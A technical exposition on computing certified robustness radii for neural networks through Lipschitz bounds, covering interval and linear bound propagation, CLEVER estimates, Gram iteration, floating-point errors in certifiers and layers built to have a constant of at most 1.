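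### An interval for every derivative

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a score difference with one hidden layer, it has a single row. The derivative with respect to input k is

Σ_r v_r s_r W_rk,

where v_r is the outgoing weight of neuron r, s_r its slope and W_rk its weight from input k. Neurons that stay on contribute v_r W_rk. For the upper limit of the derivative, one adds the positive products v_r W_rk of all the unsettled neurons, and for the lower limit one adds the negative products. Let M_k be the larger of the two limits in absolute value. The dual norm ‖M‖_q is then a sound bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

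In network A at x = 1, both neurons are unsettled once R exceeds 1. The derivative is s_1 − s_2, which lies between −1 and 1, so the bound is 1 for a ball of any size and the certified radius is the full distance of 4. Hein and Andriushchenko's pairwise bound certifies only 2.83. In network B at x = 3, the interval and pairwise bounds both certify the full distance of 2.

Networks A and B make this method look tighter than it generally is, because they have only one input. A single derivative reaches its limit at some choice of slopes, but with several inputs the worst choice for one derivative may not be the worst for another. The function ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) has the derivatives s_1 + s_2 and s_1 − s_2. In a ball around the origin their largest absolute values are 2 and 1, so the bound for ℓ∞ perturbations is 3. The two derivatives never reach these values together, and the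 true constant is 2.

The error can grow with the number of inputs. One example is a network with d inputs that sums the outputs of d neurons, whose weight vectors are mutually perpendicular and have entries of 1 and −1. Around the origin, the ℓ∞ bound is more than d²/2, while the true constant is at most d√d. With 1,024 inputs, the bound is at least 16 times the true constant.

### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

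Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lip in 2018 alongside Fast-Lin, which bounds the scores themselves. Fast-Lip extends the interval calculation to ReLU networks of any depth, working one layer at a time, and applies to any ℓp norm. They report that the two algorithms handle networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core.

The bounds become looser with depth because the uncertainty in one layer's derivatives multiplies that of the next. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) states that Fast-Lip gives useful certified radii only for networks with fewer than four layers. Its algorithm, also called RecurJac, reduces this looseness by delaying the use of intervals.

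For example, the output's derivative with respect to each of two first-layer neurons might be s, the slope of an unsettled neuron in the second layer. Both first-layer neurons are on, and their weights from the input are 1 and −1. The derivative with respect to the input is s − s = 0, but plain intervals treat the two copies of s as separate numbers and return the range from −1 to 1. Because neither first-layer neuron's derivative can be negative, RecurJac can fix the first-layer slopes at their worst values and merge the two weight matrices into one. The merged weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is exact. The same step then applies to the merged network, which has one layer fewer. Only derivatives whose sign is unknown still need separate intervals.

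RecurJac also accepts any activation whose slope lies between 0 and some constant, which includes tanh and the sigmoid. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it adds the derivatives of known sign before bounding them. For example, the function 2x_1 + 2x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) has the derivatives 2 + s and 2 − s, where s is the slope of the ReLU and lies between 0 and 1. Bounding each separately gives 3 + 2 = 5, but their sum is always 4.

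Zhang and colleagues calculate that RecurJac's recursion multiplies the computation Fast-Lip needs by at most the number of layers. On a ten-layer CIFAR10 network with 7,808 hidden neurons, RecurJac computed a local constant in 10.5 seconds on one core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip. Two versions that start from the input were sometimes slightly tighter but took one hour and five hours. On small balls, RecurJac's constants were up to 100 times smaller than Fast-Lip's, although each of these comparisons used a single image.

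RecurJac also gets a larger radius out of the same constants. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem uses the steepest slope in the whole ball, but the first part of the way to the boundary lies in smaller balls, whose constants are smaller. If L(t) is the constant on the ball of radius t, the score gap can fall by at most

∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt ≤ R · L(R).

For the gap 1 − x² from the discussion of that theorem, L(t) = 2t and the integral is R², so the certified radius at x = 0 rises from 0.71 to the true distance of 1. In practice, a finite sum replaces the integral and uses the constant at the outer end of each step, which keeps the result sound. Thirty steps give a radius of 0.98 in this example.

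Zhang and colleagues used 30 steps to certify MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. The table gives ℓ∞ radii against the runner-up class, averaged over 100 images. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 0.3.

| Network | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | RecurJac / Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary training | 0.018 | 0.023 | 1.25 |
| 3 layers, adversarial training | 0.096 | 0.116 | 1.20 |
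| 4 layers, ordinary training | 0.016 | 0.021 | 1.31 |
| 4 layers, adversarial training | 0.042 | 0.074 | 1.74 |

RecurJac's advantage is larger with four layers than with three. Zhang and colleagues take the results as a sign that adversarial training is an effective defence. It raised the certified radii several-fold, but they remain well below 0.3.

Intervals on derivatives can also show where a gradient cannot vanish. If they show that one partial derivative is always positive or always negative in a region, the gradient is nonzero throughout it. Zhang and colleagues found that the region with this guarantee shrinks as networks get deeper, and concluded that the best adversarial examples become harder to find. But the intervals also widen with depth, so the region may shrink partly because the bounds are looser.

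### Linear functions on the backward pass

RecurJac falls back on intervals when a derivative could have either sign. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) use linear functions in that case too. They bound the Clarke Jacobian, the matrix version of Clarke's generalised gradient.

Backpropagation multiplies the derivative J with respect to a neuron's output by the neuron's slope s. Suppose J lies between L < 0 and U > 0, and s between 0 and 1. For a given J, the largest possible product is J itself if J is positive and 0 otherwise, which is ReLU(J). The smallest is −ReLU(−J). The lines that bound ReLU therefore work again:

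−L(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ sJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

RecurJac uses the same bounds, L and U, for every value of J. Shi and colleagues prove that no straight-line bounds are tighter than theirs, and that RecurJac is the special case of their method in which the lines are flat.

Sloping lines help because they let related derivatives cancel. Suppose two unsettled neurons have derivatives J and −J, with J between −1 and 1, and both receive the same input with weight 1. The derivative with respect to that input is s_1 J − s_2 J, which never exceeds 1. Flat lines bound each neuron's contribution by 1, giving a total of 2. The sloping upper lines are (J + 1)/2 and (−J + 1)/2, and their sum is 1 because the J terms cancel.

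The method covers only the ℓ∞ norm, for both the input and the scores. Shi and colleagues explain that linear propagation bounds each neuron separately, and that its bounds could become much looser in the Euclidean norm. The next table shows average bounds over 100 test images, computed without splitting the ball. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
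|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense, 20 neurons per hidden layer | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutions | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR10, 2 convolutions | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR10, 4 convolutions | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutions | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutions | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

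The times are for a graphics processor. RecurJac's own program could not handle the last four networks, so Shi and colleagues put its flat lines into their software. The CIFAR10 network with four convolutions has about 94,000 hidden neurons, far more than the semidefinite methods had handled. Shi and colleagues say that residual networks with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet remain out of reach.

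A bound can be hundreds of times smaller than the product bound and still certify only a very small radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, the whole-vector formula divides the margin by twice the constant, so for a margin of 10, the bound of 1.05 million gives a radius of about 0.000005. A smaller ball might give a smaller constant, but ordinary training does nothing to keep these networks' slopes low.

### Larger balls and splitting

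A larger ball widens the range of every neuron, so more neurons become unsettled. In network B at x = 3, for example, the bound jumps from 1 to 2 when R passes 3. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on a small dense network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer.

| Radius of the ball | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constant (LipMIP) | 15.49 | 15.71 | unfinished | unfinished |
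| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Shi and colleagues | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Shi and colleagues, with splitting | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| Product bound | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

On the smallest ball, every local method is exact to two decimals. The local Lipschitz constant cannot decrease as the ball grows, so it is at least 15.71 at radius 0.1, and the bound with splitting is at most 4% too large there. At radius 0.2, nobody knows how much of the increase in the bounds comes from an increase in the constant itself. RecurJac's bound is twice the product bound, and the bound of Shi and colleagues without splitting also exceeds the product bound. LipSDP's global bound, converted from the Euclidean norm, is 27.27, which is lower than all of these.

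Depth has a similar effect. With eight layers of 32 neurons, RecurJac gave a bound of 195, compared with 181 for the product bound and 36 for Shi and colleagues' method. But on a two-layer network, RecurJac was slightly tighter than Shi and colleagues' method, at 15.45 compared with 16.00. The proof that sloping lines are tighter assumes that both methods start from the same neuron ranges, and the two programs may have computed different ones.

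Splitting uses LipBaB's branch-and-bound idea with tighter bounds on each piece. The program splits on the neuron with the widest gap between its two lines, weighted by the neuron's influence on the result. Splitting on k neurons could produce 2ᵏ pieces. About 50 seconds of splitting lowered the average bound from 688 to 397 on the dense MNIST network, but a minute lowered it only from 5,473 to 5,459 on the convolutional one.

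Shi and colleagues describe splits that leave the ranges of the other neurons unchanged. In network B with a ball of radius 4 around x = 3, splitting on both neurons would then leave a piece in which both are on, even though no input in the ball turns both on, and the bound would remain at 2. LipBaB uses linear programs to discard such impossible pieces.

According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), bound propagation with splitting is nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming and can handle somewhat larger models. The table above supports the claim about tightness for a small network and a small ball, but there is no exact value to compare with for the convolutional networks.

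Recent work extends these methods to smooth activations. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) computes an interval matrix that contains the Jacobian at every point in a box, for any differentiable activation with computable bounds on its values and slopes. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds each activation's slope with linear functions of the neuron's input, preserving the slope's dependence on the input, which a fixed interval discards. It uses these gradient bounds to verify control barrier functions, which describe a set of safe states that a controlled system must not leave. Xu and Sivaranjani use similar slope ranges in a semidefinite method for the Euclidean norm.

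### Bounding the scores directly

The intervals and linear functions that bound a Jacobian can also bound the score gap f_c − f_j between the predicted class c and a rival class j. For each rival, linear propagation gives a function ⟨A, x⟩ + β that never exceeds this gap on the ball of radius R. If all these functions have a positive minimum on the ball, the prediction cannot change there. A search over R finds the largest ball the method can certify. Fast-Lin works this way for ReLU networks. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), extends it to other activations and chooses the linear bounds separately for each neuron.

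If no neuron is unsettled in the ball, the gap is a linear function there and both methods give the same radius. Both also certify a radius of 4 for network A and 2 for network B.

Computing a certified radius from a Lipschitz constant loses information when the gap changes at different rates in different directions. For example, the gap 1 + x + 9 ReLU(x) equals 1 at x = 0. To the right it rises with slope 10, which is harmless, and to the left it falls with slope 1 and reaches zero at x = −1, so the true radius is 1. A Lipschitz constant limits rises and falls alike, so even the exact constant gives a certified radius of only 0.1. Integrating over smaller balls doesn't help, because the exact constant is 10 on every ball around 0.

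A direct method needs only a lower bound on the gap. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower line of slope 0, as CROWN can, gives the bound 1 + x, which certifies the full distance of 1. Fast-Lin instead makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). This slope is 1/2 on a ball centred at zero, so the bound becomes 1 + 5.5x and certifies a radius of only 0.18.

Direct methods still can't be both fast and tight on every network. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest class-changing ℓ1 perturbation within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network of n neurons.

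A direct bound limits only how far the scores can move from their values at one chosen centre, while a Lipschitz constant limits the change between any two points in the ball and can therefore be used for many inputs. Certifying a single input at a single radius does not require that generality, so a direct bound avoids having to cover the other pairs of points.

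## Estimates that carry no guarantee

Sampling gradients takes much less computation than bounding every gradient in a ball. But the largest sampled norm is only a lower bound on the local constant, so a radius computed from it may be too large.

Random samples cover a ball poorly when the network has many inputs. With 784 inputs, the points within half the radius make up about 10⁻²³⁶ of the volume, and more than half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. Nearly every sample therefore falls close to the edge of the ball, so sampling misses a steep region near the center.

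Luo and colleagues used gradient ascent on the gradient norm to check the constants of activation functions. This method usually gets closer to the global maximum, but it can stop at a local one. Either method can still disprove a claimed upper bound by finding a slope above it.

### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues tried to extrapolate from the sampled gradients to the true maximum. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), works as follows for a score gap g = f_c − f_j:

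1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around the input, compute ‖∇g‖_q at each, and keep the largest value.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Under this distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most y is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 for y above a.
4. Use the fitted a, the distribution's upper end, as the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the smaller of g(x)/a and R.

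The fitted a lies above every sampled value, but it can be above or below the true constant.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples approaches a nontrivial limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because gradient norms are bounded and only this family has a finite upper end. But the maxima of some bounded quantities approach the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper end. Weng and colleagues also show that the gradient norm takes only finitely many values for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With enough samples, its maximum becomes constant, and none of the three families applies.

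For every network, a goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution on at least 93% of the images. But a good fit to the observed maxima cannot rule out a steep region that no sample has reached.

One batch took 2.9 seconds for the image network MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on a single graphics card. Running 500 batches for one image and one target class therefore takes about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3, though Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

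The table compares average ℓ2 scores with the average distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses gradient descent to search for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class.

| Network | Target class | Attack distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3 | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| CIFAR10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
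| MNIST, convolutional | least likely | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| MNIST, convolutional, bounded ReLU | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |

On two of these networks the average score exceeds the average attack distance, which could not happen with certified radii. The samples came from balls of radius 5, so on Inception-v3 nearly all of them were about eight times as far from the image as the adversarial example.

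Bounded ReLU is a defence that caps each neuron's output at a fixed value. On MNIST it multiplied the score by 2.6 but left the attack distance almost unchanged. A neuron at its cap has zero slope, so the samples may have fallen in many flat regions even though the boundary was no farther away.

### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary. Goodfellow's example puts a staircase function h, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit, in front of an ordinary network g. The combined function g(h(x)) is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant, although the network is about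 as easy to fool as before.

CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction p of each step, their slope is 1/p, so narrowing them makes them steeper and less likely to be sampled. For 784 pixels and p = 10⁻¹², at least one of CLEVER's 512,000 samples would land on a ramp in only about one run in 2,500.

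Goodfellow adds that rounding can have the same effect by accident, for example when a sigmoid neuron saturates and its computed gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER's output does not indicate when this has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in a second paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and that random sampling is likely to escape a small masked region. They also say that CLEVER is for designers who know what is inside the network. A designer who knows about h can apply it on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass, a technique from research on attacks.

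Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two such transformations, JPEG compression and a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.278 with JPEG and 0.262 with fewer bits. The masking no longer raised the score, and they conclude that the concerns "can be safely eliminated".

This deals with masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that case and was mainly worried about masking that nobody notices. Using raw scores does not help with saturated neurons in the hidden layers either.

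The corrected score can also be wrong for the transformed network. Suppose h rounds down to a whole number and the score gap is h(x) − 0.5. At x = 1 the gap is 0.5, and treating h as the identity gives a slope of 1, so the score is 0.5. But h rounds any x just below 1 down to 0, which makes the gap −0.5, so the true distance is zero.

The reply also introduces a second-order score. If γ is the gap at x, b the gradient norm there, and a the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball, the radius is

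r = min(R, (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a).

For the gap 1 − x² at x = 0, this formula gives the exact distance of 1, whereas Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem gives 0.71. It is a valid certificate if a is a proven upper bound, but Weng and colleagues again estimate a from samples.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Methods that are sound in theory can still contain estimates that carry no guarantee. Power iteration, the usual way to compute the layer norms for the product bound, approaches each norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm.

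Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with G_1 = W and repeatedly computes G_{t+1} = G_tᵀG_t, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never below the largest singular value. Taking the matching root of ‖G_t‖_F therefore gives an upper bound on ‖W‖ at every step:

‖W‖ ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (Σ_i σ_i^(2^t))^(1/2^t),

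where the σ_i are the singular values of W. The next table applies both methods to a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 9, whose norm is 10. Power iteration starts in the direction (1, 3).

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 9.10 | 9.15 | 9.21 | 9.29 | 9.39 | 9.49 |
| Gram iteration | 13.45 | 11.34 | 10.46 | 10.11 | 10.01 | 10.0002 |

From the starting direction (0, 1), power iteration would return 9 at every iteration. Errors also multiply across layers. If 20 layers each had a norm of 10 and the program returned 9.49 for each, the product would be only 35% of the correct value, and the radius would be 2.8 times too large. The product bound is often loose enough to hide such an error, but this is not guaranteed.

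In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps every time, while power iteration needed more than 2,000 and sometimes up to 5,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices, but Gram iteration still took less total time to reach the same accuracy. They also tested an earlier method that gives an upper bound in theory but uses power iteration internally. For one layer of the image network ResNet18, it returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05.

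Programs rescale the matrix at each Gram step to avoid overflow, and the result is an upper bound only if they undo the scaling at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the guarantee from the Frobenius norm to every consistent matrix norm, meaning one where the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. Delattre and colleagues' proof for convolutions assumes the image wraps around at its edges, but most networks pad it with zeros.

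### Repairing a solver's answer

A semidefinite solver satisfies constraints only to within a numerical tolerance, so the largest eigenvalue η of LipSDP's matrix M(ρ, T) may be slightly positive. If it is, √ρ may be slightly too small to be a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The proof of LipSDP shows how to correct this. With one hidden layer, an eigenvalue of η weakens its conclusion to

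‖W_2 s‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖² + η(‖δ‖² + ‖s‖²).

Since ReLU never increases distances, ‖s‖ is at most ‖W_1‖‖δ‖. A sound bound is therefore

L = √(ρ + η(1 + ‖W_1‖²)).

Network B with both biases equal to 1 has a true Lipschitz constant of 2. If the solver returns ρ = 3.999 with multipliers of 2, the uncorrected bound is 1.99975, which is too low. The largest eigenvalue is about 0.000333 and ‖W_1‖² = 2, so the correction raises ρ by 0.001 and the bound to just above 2.

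Before computing η, one has to set any negative multiplier to zero. The computed eigenvalue also needs an allowance for rounding. Weyl's inequality helps bound the rounding error, since changing a symmetric matrix by E moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖. For deeper networks, the bracket gains a term ‖W_k‖² ⋯ ‖W_1‖² for every hidden layer k, so even a tiny η can matter if the layer norms are large.

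### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a certifier's calculations wrong, and it can also make the deployed network differ from the one in the proof. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found rounding errors in the calculations of a certifier published by Leino and colleagues. For networks with extremely small weights, these errors made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant of zero and certify every input at any radius.

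They also found two ordinary programming errors. One certified any output whose scores were all equal, although a tie lies on the decision boundary. The other, in the rescaling step of power iteration, made the constants too small for some weights. On an MNIST network altered to trigger the second error, the program reported certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

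A network still makes rounding errors even if its certifier uses exact arithmetic. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart. If a network adds a million to a signal and later subtracts it, a signal of 0.031 becomes 0 and one of 0.032 becomes 0.0625. Two signals that round differently end up at least 0.0625 apart, however close they were, so the computed function is a staircase like Goodfellow's and has no Lipschitz constant.

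Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. On three normally trained networks, Murray found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search of the test images at the usual radii found none. Murray then altered the networks' biases so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors in floating point. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% of those on CIFAR10. Rounding therefore seems to matter little for normally trained networks, but a certificate that ignores it is unsafe if the weights come from an untrusted source.

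### Formally verified certifiers

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration with exact fractions, shortens the matrix entries to 16 decimal places at each step, and tracks the resulting error with Weyl's inequality. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and covers dense ReLU networks without biases.

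Computing the constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for a CIFAR10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons. After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, against 95.76% for the unverified one, so the proof added computing time but barely reduced the number of images certified.

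Murray's method also accounts for rounding in the network. It keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. In simplified form, if rounding changes a score gap by at most e, the computed gap must exceed Lr + 2e to certify a radius r, because the gap may be e too high at the input and e too low at the perturbed point. The method must also rule out overflow, and it excludes activations that introduce rounding of their own, such as tanh.

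Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the errors. This is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions, and each input is certified in milliseconds. Allowing for rounding removed few certificates except on CIFAR10, where measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq but did not verify the Python program that applies it. Tobler and colleagues verified their program, but only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

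### Checking a reported radius

Before treating a reported radius as a certificate, a reader should check that:

- the constant is a proven upper bound, which rules out sampled gradients, CLEVER, greedy SeqLip and the LipSDP variant that depends on a false lemma;
- the constant and the perturbation use the same norm, and a radius from a local constant stops at the edge of its ball;
- the layer norms come from a method that approaches them from above, or include a proven allowance for the error, and the proof assumes the padding that the network uses;
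- someone has recomputed the eigenvalues of a semidefinite solver's answer and corrected the bound;
- the proof covers the network as it runs, including its number format and any rounding or compression of the input;
- the program refuses to certify ties;
- no known adversarial example lies inside the radius. A single one refutes the certificate, but a failed search does not confirm it.

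## Networks trained or built to have a small constant

The methods so far bound the constant of an already trained network. Training can also change the network so that an easily computed bound becomes tight. Suppose one matrix stretches the first coordinate by 10 and the next shrinks it by the same factor. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 10. Replacing both with the identity matrix gives the same function and a product bound of 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that when a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the product bound is exact only if each matrix stretches all directions equally. Most networks have many more weights than they need, so many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. Penalizing the product bound during training can help find a setting for which the bound is tight.

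For a convolutional network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues reported a global bound about 40 times the steepest slope they found anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest they found near the test inputs. Both slopes come from sampling, so the ratios are estimates, but on this network almost all of the looseness came from the bound itself rather than from using a global constant.

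Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that a global constant is enough in principle. Suppose a two-class network's local constants certify every point in a finite set at radius ε. Two points with different labels must then be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls and need both labels. Now consider the score

g(x) = ½ (distance from x to the nearest point of class 2 − distance from x to the nearest point of class 1).

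Each distance changes by at most as much as x does, so g has a global constant of at most 1. At a point of class 1, the second distance is zero and the first is more than 2ε. The score is therefore above ε, and the global constant certifies the point. (Leino and colleagues use a slightly different score.)

This g is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem does not guarantee that it classifies new inputs well. Leino and colleagues add that training may fail to find a suitable network.

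### Putting the bound into the loss

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, trains a network to have a certified radius of at least c at every training input. Before computing the usual loss, it adds √2 c L to the score of every class except the correct one, where L is the current bound on the network's constant. The loss is small only if the correct class still has the highest score, in which case the whole-vector formula gives a certified radius of at least c. Hein and Andriushchenko's regulariser penalises gradients only at the training points, whereas L is a bound over the whole input space.

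The bound changes with every weight update, so Tsuzuku and colleagues run one step of power iteration per update, starting from the previous step's vector. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. The resulting estimates are good enough for training. For the final certificate, they add an allowance for the estimation error, but with a single random start it is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only about 20%. More starts bring this probability close to 1, and a singular value decomposition avoids the uncertainty.

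If c is very large, the optimal network gives every input the same scores. The choice of c therefore determines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Leino and colleagues' GloRo networks build the certificate into the classifier as an extra class, ⊥, which means "not certified". If c is now the predicted class and K_j bounds the Lipschitz constant of score j, the score of the extra class is

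f_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ c of (f_j(x) + (K_c + K_j) ε).

Within a distance of ε, the score of another class j can gain at most (K_c + K_j)ε on the score of the predicted class c, where K_j is a Lipschitz constant for class j's score. The network adds this bound to each other class's score and takes the largest result as f_⊥. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and every K_j is 1. At ε = 0.8, f_⊥ is 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, which is below 5, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 1.1, f_⊥ is 5.2 and the network abstains. Replacing K_c + K_j with a cross-Lipschitz constant can give a tighter bound.

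Training uses an ordinary classification loss in which ⊥ is never the correct answer, so the loss penalizes both wrong predictions and predictions whose bound is too large to certify them. The constants are fixed after training, so certifying an input takes almost no extra time. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues report 63% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

### Layers that cannot exceed a constant of 1

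A designer can also build every layer so that its constant is at most 1 for any values of the trainable parameters. The network's constant is then also at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

Orthogonal layers are the simplest case. They multiply by a matrix W that preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. Trockman and Kolter's Cayley layer starts from any skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and uses

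W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Skew symmetry makes yᵀAy zero for every y. Therefore

‖(I − A)y‖² = ‖y‖² + ‖Ay‖² = ‖(I + A)y‖².

This also shows that I + A sends only the zero vector to zero, so it has an inverse. Substituting y = (I + A)⁻¹x into the equation gives ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖, which proves the property. For two inputs and A = [ 0, a ; −a, 0 ], W is a rotation by 2 arctan(a), so training the single number a can produce any rotation of less than a half-turn. For a convolution, one applies the formula to the small matrix at each frequency.

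Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolution, SOC, uses the matrix exponential instead:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is orthogonal, but a program has to truncate the power series that defines it. With A scaled to norm 1, six terms can give a layer with spectral norm 1.0009, while twelve terms leave an error of about two billionths.

Orthogonal layers make the Lipschitz bound exact when the activation also preserves lengths, as sorting does, and no layer has more outputs than inputs. The rows of the Jacobian are then orthonormal almost everywhere, so the gradient of the difference between any two scores has length exactly √2. No local method could find a smaller constant, but the certified radius can still be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary.

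Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer, AOL, rescales an arbitrary matrix P. With G = PᵀP, it divides column i of P by √t_i, where t_i = Σ_j |G_ij|. The proof uses the fact that x_i x_j is never larger in absolute value than (x_i² + x_j²)/2:

‖Px‖² = Σ_i Σ_j G_ij x_i x_j ≤ Σ_i Σ_j |G_ij| (x_i² + x_j²)/2 = Σ_i t_i x_i².

Dividing each column by √t_i turns the right-hand side into ‖x‖², so the rescaled matrix has norm at most 1. It may shrink some directions a lot. For example, rescaling P = [ 1, 1 ; 0, 1 ] gives singular values of 1 and 0.41.

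The third kind of layer uses LipSDP's inequality for ReLU. Araujo and colleagues' SDP-based Lipschitz layer, SLL, computes

x − 2WT⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where T is diagonal and T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. Let the input change by δ, the inputs of the neurons by a = Wᵀδ and their outputs by s. The squared change in the layer's output is

‖δ − 2WT⁻¹s‖² = ‖δ‖² − 4aᵀT⁻¹s + 4sᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹s ≤ ‖δ‖² − 4 Σ_i s_i(a_i − s_i)/t_i ≤ ‖δ‖².

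The first inequality follows from the condition on T, and the second follows from s_i(a_i − s_i) ≥ 0. SLL computes each t_i using a version of AOL's row sums with trainable weights. The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues is the special case in which every t_i is ‖W‖².

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer, which comes directly from LipSDP's constraint, computes

√2 AᵀΨ ReLU(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

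Here A and B are two blocks of weights, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales. Network A from the first section is such a layer, with Ψ = I, √2 B = (1, −1)ᵀ and √2 A = (1, 1)ᵀ. The construction guarantees a Lipschitz bound of 1 for this network, while the product bound is 2.

### The absolute value problem

Huster et al. (2018) and Anil et al. (2019) objected that constraining the norm of every layer rules out some very simple functions. For example, a ReLU network whose weight matrices all have norm at most 1 cannot compute |x|, even though |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

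To see why, suppose such a network did. Its slope would be 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, and with a slope of size 1, no layer could shrink the signal. Every neuron that carries part of the signal would therefore have to be active on both sides of zero. ReLU would then change nothing, and the slope would be W_m ⋯ W_1 on both sides, so it could not change sign. With one hidden layer, the steepest multiple of |x| that such a network can compute is |x|/2, which is network A with its output halved.

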